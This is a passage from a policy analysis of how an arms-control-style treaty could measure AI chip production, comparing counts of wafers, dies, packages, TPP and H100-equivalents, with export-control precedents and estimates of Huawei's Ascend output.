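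A package count also assigns production to the country that does the packaging, even if another country made the dies. TSMC already makes wafers in Arizona, but TrendForce reported in May 2026 that work on its first advanced packaging plant there was expected to begin that year. AsiaAI.FYI points out that some of the Arizona output may need to go to Taiwan for packaging. Those accelerators would count as Taiwan's production, and a treaty between only the United States and China would not count them until either country imported them. Each state would therefore also have to declare the unpackaged dies it sends abroad and where they go.

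The stage at which a state counts accelerators matters too. With about eight weeks between packaging and shipment, a plant that makes a steady 100,000 accelerators a month would have roughly 180,000 in progress at any time. A state that counted accelerators at packaging one year and at shipment the next could count all of these twice, and one that switched from shipment to packaging could leave them out.

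### Checking a package count

Serial numbers allow inspectors to check individual accelerators. If the state submits a list of serial numbers for the accelerators it produced, an inspector can choose a few machines in a data centre and check their accelerators' numbers against the list. A missing number is strong evidence of undeclared production, or at least of a very inaccurate list.

Consecutive numbers also reveal the total. Allied statisticians used this method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from captured tanks. If inspectors read k numbers at random from a series that begins at 1, and the highest is m, a good estimate of the total is

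N = m + m ÷ k − 1.

If the highest of 50 serial numbers is 98,000, the estimated total is about 99,960. A state that had declared 80,000 would have to explain the difference. A maker could invalidate the estimate by skipping numbers or assigning them at random, so the treaty would have to require an unbroken series for each model.

Electronic identifiers are harder to fake than printed numbers, which are easy to copy. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip can prove its identity by using this key to sign a random message. An inspector could send such a message and check the signature against the declared list. Two accelerators with the same key would reveal a forgery. This check works only if the list is complete when inspectors receive it, because the maker controls the keys and could add an undeclared accelerator later. In a package with several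 dies, each die may have its own key, so the list should show which keys belong together.

The final test log should contain every serial number in the declaration, along with the failures and retests. Inspectors can also compare the declared number of accelerators with the capacity of the test equipment. If each package occupies a test socket for half an hour, a socket available for 511 hours a month can test about 1,020 packages. A plant with 50 such sockets can test about 51,000 a month, so if it declares 80,000, it must have shortened the test or sent some packages elsewhere. Inspectors have to observe the test time themselves, since the designer can change it with a new test program.

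Substrate purchases provide a check from outside the plant. Every package needs one substrate, whether it uses an interposer from a wafer, an interposer from a panel, or EMIB. If a plant buys 110,000 substrates for one model, has 6,000 left at the end of the year and scraps 1,500, it should have assembled 102,500 packages. If it declares 97,000 accelerators and no other packages in stock or in process, it has 5,500 packages to account for.

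A substrate designed for one accelerator seldom fits another, so substrate invoices are more informative than invoices for blank wafers. Inspectors would need them from every supplier, though, and buyers are reportedly turning to several sources because of tight supply of substrates made with ABF, the insulating film between their wiring layers. Purchases of the film itself would be much weaker evidence of accelerator production, since makers of ordinary processors use it too.

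Inspectors can also count accelerators as they leave the plant. A plant making 100,000 a month would ship about 3,300 a day, or 330 trays of ten, which inspectors could scan at the loading dock. The inspectors would have to open some trays, because a packaging plant may also ship network chips and ordinary processors in similar ones.

Customers' delivery records should match the exit count, and the manufacturer may also have useful records. Wei told investors that TSMC checks the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings and racks, to make sure that its chips do not end up in storage.

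## Total computing performance in FLOP/s

Weighting each accelerator by its speed turns a count of packages into a measure of computing power. The total is the sum, over all models, of

units made × performance per unit.

If a state makes 200,000 accelerators that each perform 1,000 trillion floating-point operations per second and 100,000 that each perform 4,000 trillion, its total is 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The faster model supplies two-thirds of that total with a third of the chips. Merging several dies into one package would lower a count of packages but not the total FLOP/s.

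Performance per unit depends on which operations the designer counts and under what conditions.

### Total processing performance

American export law has a formula for the speed of an AI chip. The text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction to the rules by the Department of Commerce's export control agency. It defines total processing performance (TPP) as

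TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate computes A × B + C, the step that AI models repeat most often. The industry counts it as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which explains the 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies.

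For Nvidia's H100 the peak follows from the design. The fastest version has 132 working blocks. Each can do 2,048 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per tick of a clock that runs at 1.83 billion ticks a second. That makes 132 × 2,048 × 1.83 billion, or about 494.7 trillion a second, so

TPP = 2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830.

With 8-bit numbers, each block does twice as many operations, so TPP = 2 × 989.4 × 8, which is again about 15,830. Multiplying by the bit length cancels the speed gained from shorter numbers, as long as the speed doubles each time the length halves.

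The strictest export category starts at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. Designers have an incentive to stay just below a threshold like this, so the rules add a second test. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also falls into the category if it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of die. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 would therefore need more than 790 mm² of die area to stay out of the category.

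A treaty that added up TPP would need the second test less, because two half-speed chips would count the same as one full-speed chip. It would still need a lower limit so that states don't have to declare every phone processor. Designers could exploit that limit in the same way.

### H100-equivalents

Totals in FLOP/s can run to 23 digits, so analysts often divide them by the speed of one H100. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS (trillions of FLOP/s). Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches 1,000 TFLOPS, so it counts as about 0.51 H100-equivalents. The older Ascend 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 TFLOPS. Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,830 gives the same answer for any chip whose speed doubles when the bit length halves.

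A unit based on the H100 needs to specify the version, since Nvidia has sold more than one. The PCIe card, which has 114 working streaming multiprocessors, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,100, almost a quarter less than the fastest version.

Epoch AI's 2026 totals are 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, or about 1.7 × 10²¹ and 4.6 × 10²² FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but its chips provide less than 4 percent as much computing performance, because the average Huawei chip equals 0.59 H100s and the average Nvidia chip 3.9. These are median estimates, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's total reaches only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

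In the breakdown of Huawei's total, the value for the 910C is Epoch AI's total minus the values for the two versions of the 950.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents each | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | about 0.79 | 340,000 |

By this measure, last year's 910C ranks above its successor, the 950, which has much smaller dies. The 950 can also perform 4-bit operations at 2,000 TFLOPS, about two and a half times the 910C's implied 16-bit speed. A treaty that counted all floating-point operations equally, regardless of bit length, would therefore rank the 950 first.

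### How far the choice of rating moves the total

The speeds below for Nvidia's B300 show how much the choice matters. I calculated them by dividing Nvidia's specifications for an eight-chip board by eight.

| Rating | Speed of one B300 | Total for 1 million | Speed in TFLOPS × bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 2,250 TFLOPS | 2.25 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 36,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 4,500 TFLOPS | 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 36,000 |
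| 8-bit, sparse | 9,000 TFLOPS | 9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 72,000 |
| 4-bit, dense | 13,500 TFLOPS | 1.35 × 10²² FLOP/s | 54,000 |
| 4-bit, sparse | 18,000 TFLOPS | 1.8 × 10²² FLOP/s | 72,000 |

A state that made a million B300s could truthfully declare any of the totals in the third column, and the highest is eight times the lowest. Multiplying each total by its bit length reduces the spread to a factor of two.

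Part of the spread comes from the number format. Shorter numbers are less precise but need less circuitry and memory. Developers mostly train models with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers and increasingly run finished models with 4-bit ones. Nvidia gave the B300 extra circuitry for 4-bit work, so its speed triples between 8 and 4 bits instead of doubling, and its TPP rises from 36,000 to 54,000. The export rules use whichever format gives the highest TPP, so a B300 counts as 3.4 H100s under them and 2.3 under Epoch AI's method.

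The two sides of a treaty would probably disagree about whether to measure performance with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. A B300 is 4.5 times as fast as an Ascend 950 on 8-bit numbers and 6.75 times as fast on 4-bit ones. Under equal limits on total performance, the United States could therefore make 50 percent more B300s for every Ascend if the treaty used the 8-bit ratings instead of the 4-bit ones.

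The other part of the spread comes from sparsity. If a developer sets two of every four numbers in a model to zero, Nvidia's chips can skip them, and Nvidia advertises a higher "sparse" speed for this case. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) argues that the dense figure is the true performance of the hardware. Sparsity tends to make a model less accurate, takes more effort in training and needs more complex hardware and software. Qualcomm has an interest in the comparison because it usually quotes dense figures for its own chips. But Epoch AI and the export rules also use dense ratings, and there is little reason for a treaty to use sparse ones.

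### Peak speed, sustained speed and memory

All these ratings are peak speeds, which assume that every multiplier on the chip is busy in every clock cycle. In practice, many of them wait for data. Sustained speed on real work reflects this waiting, but it also depends heavily on software. Epoch AI cites measurements of one Nvidia system running two different software packages at the same response speed for each user. Each chip produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) a second with one package and 9,228 with the other. If a treaty counted sustained speed, a software update could raise a state's declared total almost fivefold with no new chips.

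A chip's peak speed does not depend on its software, so it probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's software is much less mature. The Chinese developer DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for lower ratings for Huawei's chips, but the reduction would have to shrink as the software improved.

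Memory bandwidth is harder to leave out because it is a property of the hardware. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368, just under another export threshold of 2,400. Its TPP is 15 percent of the H100's, but its memory bandwidth is higher, at 4 TB/s compared with 3.35 TB/s. Under a limit on total TPP, a maker could replace each H100 with 6.7 H20s, which together would have eight times the H100's memory bandwidth. The H20s could be far more useful for running a trained language model, because memory bandwidth often limits its speed.

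Epoch AI has also calculated output in H100-equivalents of bandwidth. If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM in 2026, its output would be about 1/200 of Nvidia's in arithmetic but 1/71 in bandwidth. A single formula could combine the two quantities, but the parties would have to agree on the weights, and the right weights depend on what the chips are used for. It seems simpler for each state to declare separate totals for TPP and bandwidth.

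### Limits set in firmware

A chip's peak speed also depends on its clock speed and power limit, which its maker can set in firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Nvidia rates each B300 on its eight-chip board at 13,500 TFLOPS for 4-bit numbers, but its specification for a 72-chip rack, which supplies more power to each chip, works out to 15,000 TFLOPS per chip. A packaging plant's operator may not know which product a package will go into, so a declaration based on packages needs one rating for both products.

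The more serious risk is a limit that the maker can later remove. In 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a graphics card designed to run slowly when mining cryptocurrency. Within a month the company accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. A state could cap a million accelerators at half speed, declare the capped speed, and then double their computing power in a day by distributing new firmware.

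A treaty could avoid this by rating each chip at the highest speed its silicon can sustain with every working block switched on, except blocks the maker has permanently disabled, for example by burning out tiny fuses on the die. The H100's design has 144 blocks, of which Nvidia leaves 12 unused. Those 12 would add 9 percent to the chip's TPP if they all worked and somebody could switch them back on.

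### Performance limits in export controls

Governments have used measures of computing speed in law for decades. For more than ten years, American controls on computer exports used "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced this measure after the 40 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed on a new one.

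The old formula also counted operations on short numbers. Cheap processors had gained circuits for these operations to handle sound and video, so the formula overstated their value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only 64-bit arithmetic. It multiplies peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which work on long lists of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for all others. The weights roughly reflected the share of peak speed each kind of machine achieved in practice. A vector computer with a peak of 1 trillion operations a second scored 0.9, above the export threshold of 0.75. A non-vector computer needed a peak of 2.5 trillion to reach the threshold.

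Officials considered simpler alternatives, such as counting processors, and more elaborate ones that included the bandwidth of memory and connections. They found that every alternative raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same choice.

The 2006 formula would not work for AI chips because it measures 64-bit speed. Nvidia cut the B300's 64-bit speed to make room for low-precision arithmetic, so the formula would rate it at less than a twentieth of an H100. Low-precision operations inflated the measure that the 2006 formula replaced, but they are the ones that matter most for AI. Any formula in a treaty is likely to need replacing too, perhaps within a few years.

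The bureau's method for changing formulas is worth copying. For each threshold outside the Wassenaar agreement, officials found a chip whose old score matched it, calculated that chip's new score and rounded up. A threshold of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 from the 1980s, became 0.00001 on the new scale. The officials also found a 500 MTOPS limit that their predecessors had overlooked each time they raised the main limit, which went from 260 to 2,000 in 1998. To avoid such oversights, a treaty should keep its thresholds in one place.

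The second precedent is the closest to a treaty limit on total performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, capped the computing performance that countries could import. Close allies had no national cap, while China and other countries of concern remained under a presumption of denial. Most other countries could each accumulate 790 million TPP by the end of 2027. Data centre operators that passed a security review had a separate allowance in each country, which rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. An exception for small orders allowed each recipient 26.9 million TPP a year, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

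Dividing these figures by the H100's TPP gives about 50,000, 40,000, 320,000 and 1,700 chips, so officials probably started from round numbers of H100s and converted them. Because the law was written in TPP, its ceilings would keep limiting total computing performance as chips improved. For example, the national ceiling allowed about 50,000 H100s but only about 14,600 B300s.

The rule limited each country's stock of chips, so chips that were lost, broken or resold no longer counted. It relied entirely on paperwork. Exporters added up the TPP of the chips in each order and wrote the total on the licence application. The bureau planned to track each country's total from the purchase orders and publish it on an online dashboard.

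In May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Department of Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, so the ceilings were never really tested. But in August 2026 the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, still required applicants to state the aggregate TPP of each item they wanted to export.

In January 2026 the US government eased its controls on sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as Nvidia's H200. The bandwidth limit matters because an H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but 43 percent more bandwidth. The definition of bandwidth covers memory inside and outside the package, so a designer can't stay under the limit by moving memory onto the circuit board.

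The rule also caps the quantity, but it describes the cap in two ways. According to the introduction, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the "total product shipped" to American customers. The binding text states the cap as half of the aggregate TPP of the same product. The two versions give the same result for identical chips, but a cap in TPP would allow more units if a seller could offer China a slower version of an American product. The rule seems to prevent this by identifying a product by its specifications, including TPP, bandwidth and power consumption, so a slower version would count as a different product with no American sales to measure the cap against.

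*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), interprets the cap as a number of chips: about 900,000 H200-equivalents, growing by 150,000 a quarter at first. In FLOP/s, that is almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire output in 2026. IAPS also doubts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could check some of the exporters' other promises, such as the promise that sales to China will not delay American orders. A chip's speed is easier to check because a laboratory can measure it.

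### Testing a sample

The export rules require fabs and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the strictest category, and do not require them to measure its speed. These companies can overcome the presumption with a data sheet or attestation from an approved designer, or by showing that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is somewhat higher in later years for chips without HBM. Companies can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the transistor density of the manufacturing process.

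That estimate can identify small chips, but it can't confirm a large chip's rating. Two 400 mm² dies from SMIC's most advanced process, as in the Ascend 950, would have at most about 90 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion but is twice as fast as the Ascend 950.

Inspectors therefore have to test finished accelerators. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent laboratory reviews every shipment before it leaves the United States, and may do so by testing a representative sample it selects. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, connection bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the exporter stated. A treaty would need the same test, since a state under a production limit has a reason to understate its chips' speed. The parties would also need either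 a laboratory they both trust or one each.

The basic test measures how long a chip takes to multiply two large matrices, or tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, which is 8.8 trillion for n = 16,384. A chip that finishes in 11 milliseconds has run at about 800 trillion operations per second, or 800 TFLOP/s.

The test result is a minimum for the chip's peak performance, because chips seldom reach their peak even on simple work. It would disprove a declaration of 600 TFLOPS. It would be consistent with a declaration of 989 TFLOPS, the rating for an H100 on 16-bit numbers, but it would also seem to confirm a declaration of 820 TFLOPS, which is 17 percent too low.

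Inspectors can find the maximum by repeating the calculation that produced the H100's TPP. They would open a sample chip, count its blocks under a microscope and measure the clock speed while the chip runs. The designer would have to supply the number of multipliers in each block, though careful timing tests could reveal a large understatement.

A dishonest maker could also write firmware that recognises the test and slows the chip down. Inspectors could make this harder by writing their own test programs and sampling chips from working data centres as well as from the plant. Power consumption could also help them detect a slowed chip. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to report each chip's peak power at maximum TPP. If a chip drew 700 watts in the test but its board and cooling could handle 1,400, inspectors would have reason to investigate.

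Inspectors then multiply the rating by the verified number of units. If the count is right to within 1 percent and the rating to within 5 percent, the total is right to within about 6 percent. These errors are small compared with the factor of eight that comes from leaving the format undefined. To avoid arguing over ratings every year, the parties could fix a value for each model in an annex, as some arms treaties do for types of weapon, and retest a model when its maker changes the firmware or design. Similarly, the January 2026 rule requires exporters to explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch.

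Declaring total FLOP/s would expose fewer trade secrets than declaring a count of good dies, because chip designers advertise their peak speeds. But a government that designed an accelerator for its own use might not publish a data sheet. Inspectors would then have to establish the chip's peak speed from samples alone.

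## The same output stated in all five units

Each month, a fab that starts 10,000 wafers of a large AI processor can supply about 294,000 to 500,000 working accelerators if each contains one logic die, and half as many if each contains two. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about die yield. These figures assume the packaging plant can get enough memory and interposers, but at least one of the two has usually been in short supply since 2024.

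### From 10,000 wafer starts to H100-equivalents

Nvidia's H100 can serve as the one-die chip and its B300 as the two-die chip. For simplicity, suppose that their dies are the same size, that a wafer holds 60 of either, and that the fab finishes every wafer it starts. Epoch AI's range for die yield is 50 to 85 percent, so the fab gets 300,000 to 510,000 good dies a month. The packaging plant uses them all, and 98 percent of its packages pass the final test.

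An H100 needs five HBM stacks and a B300 needs eight. A CoWoS wafer holds 28 H100 packages or, by the same layout method, about 16 B300s. One B300 equals 2.27 H100s on dense 8-bit arithmetic.

| Monthly quantity | One-die chip (H100) | Two-die chip (B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Good dies | 300,000–510,000 | 300,000–510,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 1.5–2.55 million | 1.2–2.04 million |
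| CoWoS wafers used | 10,700–18,200 | 9,400–15,900 |
| Working accelerators | 294,000–500,000 | 147,000–250,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 294,000–500,000 | 334,000–568,000 |

The figures for HBM stacks and CoWoS wafers include the packages that fail.

If a state switched the whole fab from H100s to B300s, its declared output would stay the same in wafer starts and good dies. It would fall by half in accelerators and by a fifth in HBM stacks, and rise by 14 percent in H100-equivalents. That last figure would be about 70 percent if the treaty used the export rules' formula, which rates the B300 by its 4-bit speed.

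These 10,000 wafers are a small share of advanced wafer output, but making them into B300s takes a much larger share of packaging and memory supply. By Epoch AI's estimates, they were about 3 percent of the wafers TSMC finished each month on its 3 nm and 5 nm lines at the end of 2025. Turning them into B300s would have taken 13 to 23 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and, assuming HBM costs $15 per gigabyte, 17 to 29 percent of the world's HBM.

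The conversion also works backwards. To find how many logic wafers went into a number of accelerators, Epoch AI uses

wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per wafer × die yield × packaging yield),

where "accelerators per wafer" is the number a perfect wafer would supply, or 30 for the B300. For 100,000 B300s the answer is 4,000 wafers at the highest die yield and 6,800 at the lowest. A state whose true yield was 85 percent could therefore start 6,800 wafers, declare all of them, declare 100,000 B300s and hide another 70,000. Partners who knew only Epoch AI's range would see nothing wrong with the two figures.

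### Where the error comes from

Even an outsider who knows the design of the chip and the number of wafers has to estimate three factors.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 50% | 85% | 1.70 |
| Gross dies per wafer, with and without edge loss | 60 | 63 | 1.05 |
| Packaging yield | 95% | 99% | 1.04 |

If all three were wrong in the same direction, the highest estimate would be 1.86 times the lowest. If the errors were independent, that ratio would be about 1.71, barely wider than the range for die yield alone. An inspector who learned that the die yield was between 70 and 75 percent would cut the worst-case ratio from 1.86 to 1.17.

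When a plant is growing, assumptions about timing can affect an output estimate more than yield does. Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output started from an outside estimate that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and 30,000 in 2026. Epoch treated the 30,000 as the rate at the end of 2026, not the year's average, and allowed five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished accelerator. Those two assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

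Misreading a unit can also double a figure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies, two to a package, so the number of accelerators was 3 million. Epoch AI's own estimate, derived from Nvidia's revenue, was 2.54 million, about 15 percent lower. Anyone who took "GPUs" to mean packages would have thought Epoch AI had missed more than half of Nvidia's output.

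### The scarcest input

The table of conversions assumes that the fab's dies limit production. In general, the number of accelerators is the packaging yield times the smallest of three quantities:

- good dies ÷ dies per accelerator
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator
- CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer

If the fab in the example has a die yield of 70 percent, it produces 420,000 good dies, enough for 210,000 B300 packages. The packaging plant has 12,000 CoWoS wafers, enough for 192,000 packages, but only 1.2 million HBM stacks, enough for 150,000. It therefore assembles 150,000 packages, of which 147,000 work. If the fab doubled its wafer starts, the plant would still produce only 147,000 working packages.

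Die yield no longer affects the result either. An outsider who knew the number of stacks could estimate output to within a few percent, but one who knew only the number of wafers could still be off by the full factor of 1.7 and would probably guess too high.

The plant builds up 120,000 surplus dies each month, or 1.44 million in a year. If memory then became plentiful, those dies would be enough for 720,000 packages on top of new production. The rule's inputs therefore have to include opening stocks as well as what suppliers make during the year.

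The rule applies to one design at a time. If a designer also sells a model without HBM, as Huawei does, its total output is the sum of the two models' output. Huawei has also drawn on large stocks of foreign parts, so estimates of its production are a good test of how much the choice of unit can mislead.

### What outsiders counted in 2025

Huawei has mostly kept its production figures secret. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". Bloomberg Law's headline, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), referred to output instead of capacity.

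Other forecasts were several times higher. The securities firm Mizuho put the 910A, 910B and 910C together at more than 700,000 units, in a note quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei will likely sell over 700,000 units of its Ascend 910*. TechNode describes these units as shipments. In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast 805,000 units, 653,000 of them 910Cs, in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Epoch AI's figure is 800,000.

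The distinction between models matters because a 910B has one main logic die and a 910C has two. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, which reprints a September 2025 Bloomberg report, gives Huawei's figure for the year as up to 1 million dies, including those in inventory. About 300,000 of the finished chips would be 910Cs.

After the year ended, the market research company IDC put Huawei's shipments within China at about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

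| Estimate for 2025 | Published figure | What it counts | Implied logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | at most 200,000 | Capacity for Ascend chips | 200,000–400,000 |
| Mizuho | over 700,000 | Shipments of three models | 700,000–1.4 million |
| Gulf News | up to 1 million | Dies, including inventory | up to 1 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Accelerators, mostly 910Cs | about 1.46 million |
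| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Accelerators produced | 800,000–1.6 million |
| IDC | 812,000 | Accelerators shipped in China | 812,000–1.62 million |

The ranges in the last column run from the value if every chip has one die to the value if every chip has two. The calculation for Patel and colleagues counts every unit other than the 910C as a one-die chip.

Four of the six figures count accelerators and lie within 16 percent of one another. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI says it compiles its Huawei volumes from other analysts' estimates, so its figure can't count as separate confirmation of the SemiAnalysis figure. IDC's number deserves the most weight, since it covers shipments that had already happened.

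Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis also disagree about a fact, the number of 910Cs, and counting accelerators makes that disagreement look small. If 300,000 910Cs used 600,000 of the million dies in the Bloomberg report, the other 400,000 could have gone into one-die chips, for a total of 700,000 accelerators, only 13 percent below the SemiAnalysis figure. In dies, however, the SemiAnalysis figure is 46 percent higher, because SemiAnalysis expected more than twice as many 910Cs. The gap in computing power would be about the same, with roughly 575,000 H100-equivalents for SemiAnalysis and 395,000 for Bloomberg.

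Kessler's figure is the outlier, and the difference between dies and packages can't explain it. Even if all 200,000 of his chips had two dies, they would have needed only 400,000 dies, against the 1.46 million in the SemiAnalysis forecast. His figure may cover only the chips available to customers. According to Gulf News, Huawei told customers in 2025 that it could sell them 200,000 910Cs, with another 100,000 reserved for its own cloud business and perhaps some state projects. Kessler may have had a number like that in mind, or the match may be a coincidence.

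His superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, gave the same figure of 200,000, which TrendForce's paraphrase applies to advanced Chinese chips such as those used for AI training or in smartphones. The figure can't be right if it includes smartphone chips, because Huawei alone sells tens of millions of phones a year.

Kessler might also have meant only what China could make in its own factories. That would make a great difference, because Huawei had a large stock of dies from Taiwan.

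### The dies from TSMC

Epoch AI reports that Huawei got around US export controls by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through a shell company. SemiAnalysis estimates that these wafers produced more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, which can be used in either the 910B or the 910C. Government sources had earlier told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the number was more than 2 million.

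Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* explains how CSIS converted its figure. Two million dies are enough for 1 million 910Cs, and industry sources said that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, which leaves 750,000. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* counts the same dies as "chips", which gives a number 2.7 times as high. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) also refers to nearly three million "chips" made for the shell company. With the same packaging losses, 2.9 million dies would yield about 1.09 million 910Cs.

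The purchase price is a rough check on the number of dies. A wafer holds about 76 dies of the 910C's size, of which 38 to 64 would work at yields of 50 to 85 percent. If $500 million bought 2.9 million good dies, the price per wafer was roughly $6,600 to $11,100. If it bought 2 million, the price per wafer was $9,500 to $16,200. Both ranges are below the $17,500 that Epoch AI uses for a wafer from the newer 5 nm process, so the purchase price fits either estimate.

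The larger stock would have covered almost everything Huawei shipped in two years. SemiAnalysis estimates that the company shipped 507,000 units in 2024, most of them 910Bs, which would have contained between 507,000 and about 760,000 dies. Together with 1.46 million in 2025, that makes 2 to 2.2 million dies in finished chips. If a quarter of all packages failed, Huawei would have needed 2.6 to 3 million dies to begin with. (It probably needed fewer, since a one-die package is easier to assemble.)

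IDC's count shows that Kessler's 200,000 was off by a factor of four as a forecast of Huawei's output, but the figure could still be right as an estimate of what China could have made from its own silicon. A count of finished accelerators doesn't show where the dies came from, which a treaty partner would need to know to judge how fast Huawei could expand.

### SMIC's contribution

Estimates of domestic production differ on SMIC's capacity, its yield and the share of its wafers that go to Ascend chips. CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm capacity at 20,000 wafers a month and its yield at around 20 percent, according to TrendForce. Mizuho estimated the yield at 30 percent. SemiAnalysis expected capacity for 7 nm and below to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

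Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a plan to raise SMIC's 7 nm and 5 nm capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting point of 20,000, which supports CSIS's figure. The same article puts SMIC's combined capacity at 22 nm and below, a much wider category, at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025.

Even at the low figures, SMIC could have made a lot of Ascend chips. At a yield of 20 percent, a wafer supplies about 15 good 910C dies. If SMIC had used all 20,000 wafers a month for these dies, it would have made 3.6 million in a year, enough for almost 1.4 million 910Cs after packaging losses. Making 200,000 of these chips would have taken about 15 percent of its capacity. A low estimate for Huawei therefore depends on SMIC mostly making other products, such as phone processors, as it did in 2025.

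Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. At a yield of 30 percent, that would take roughly 9,100 wafers a month, a fifth of the monthly capacity of 45,000. Compared with the 15 percent case, the capacity is 2.25 times as high, the yield 1.5 times and Huawei's share of the wafers 1.4 times. Multiplied together, these three factors give almost five times as many dies, so none of the difference comes from the choice of unit.

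The SemiAnalysis report is not always consistent. It says that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies a month, but that many wafers hold only about 1.5 million dies of the 910C's size, including defective ones. The sentence makes sense if it means millions a year. The report also says that with unlimited memory Huawei would have made 1.175 million accelerators in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with SMIC making enough dies for nearly 1.5 million.

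According to The Wire China, Nvidia told the US government that it expected Huawei to sell 1 million AI chips in 2025 and SMIC to have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of that year. Nvidia wanted permission to sell in China, and evidence of a strong Chinese rival helped its case, so its estimate should be discounted somewhat. Even so, the estimate is lower than the SemiAnalysis figure for SMIC.

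### The memory from Samsung

SemiAnalysis thinks a shortage of memory, not logic, kept Huawei from making more than 805,000 accelerators in 2025. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million HBM stacks that China acquired, including 7 million that arrived in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement.

Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. The 1.6 million figure is from SemiAnalysis and leaves out packaging losses. If 80 percent of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, the number falls to 1.3 million. Huawei had also used some of the stacks in 910Bs and had to share the stock with other Chinese designers.

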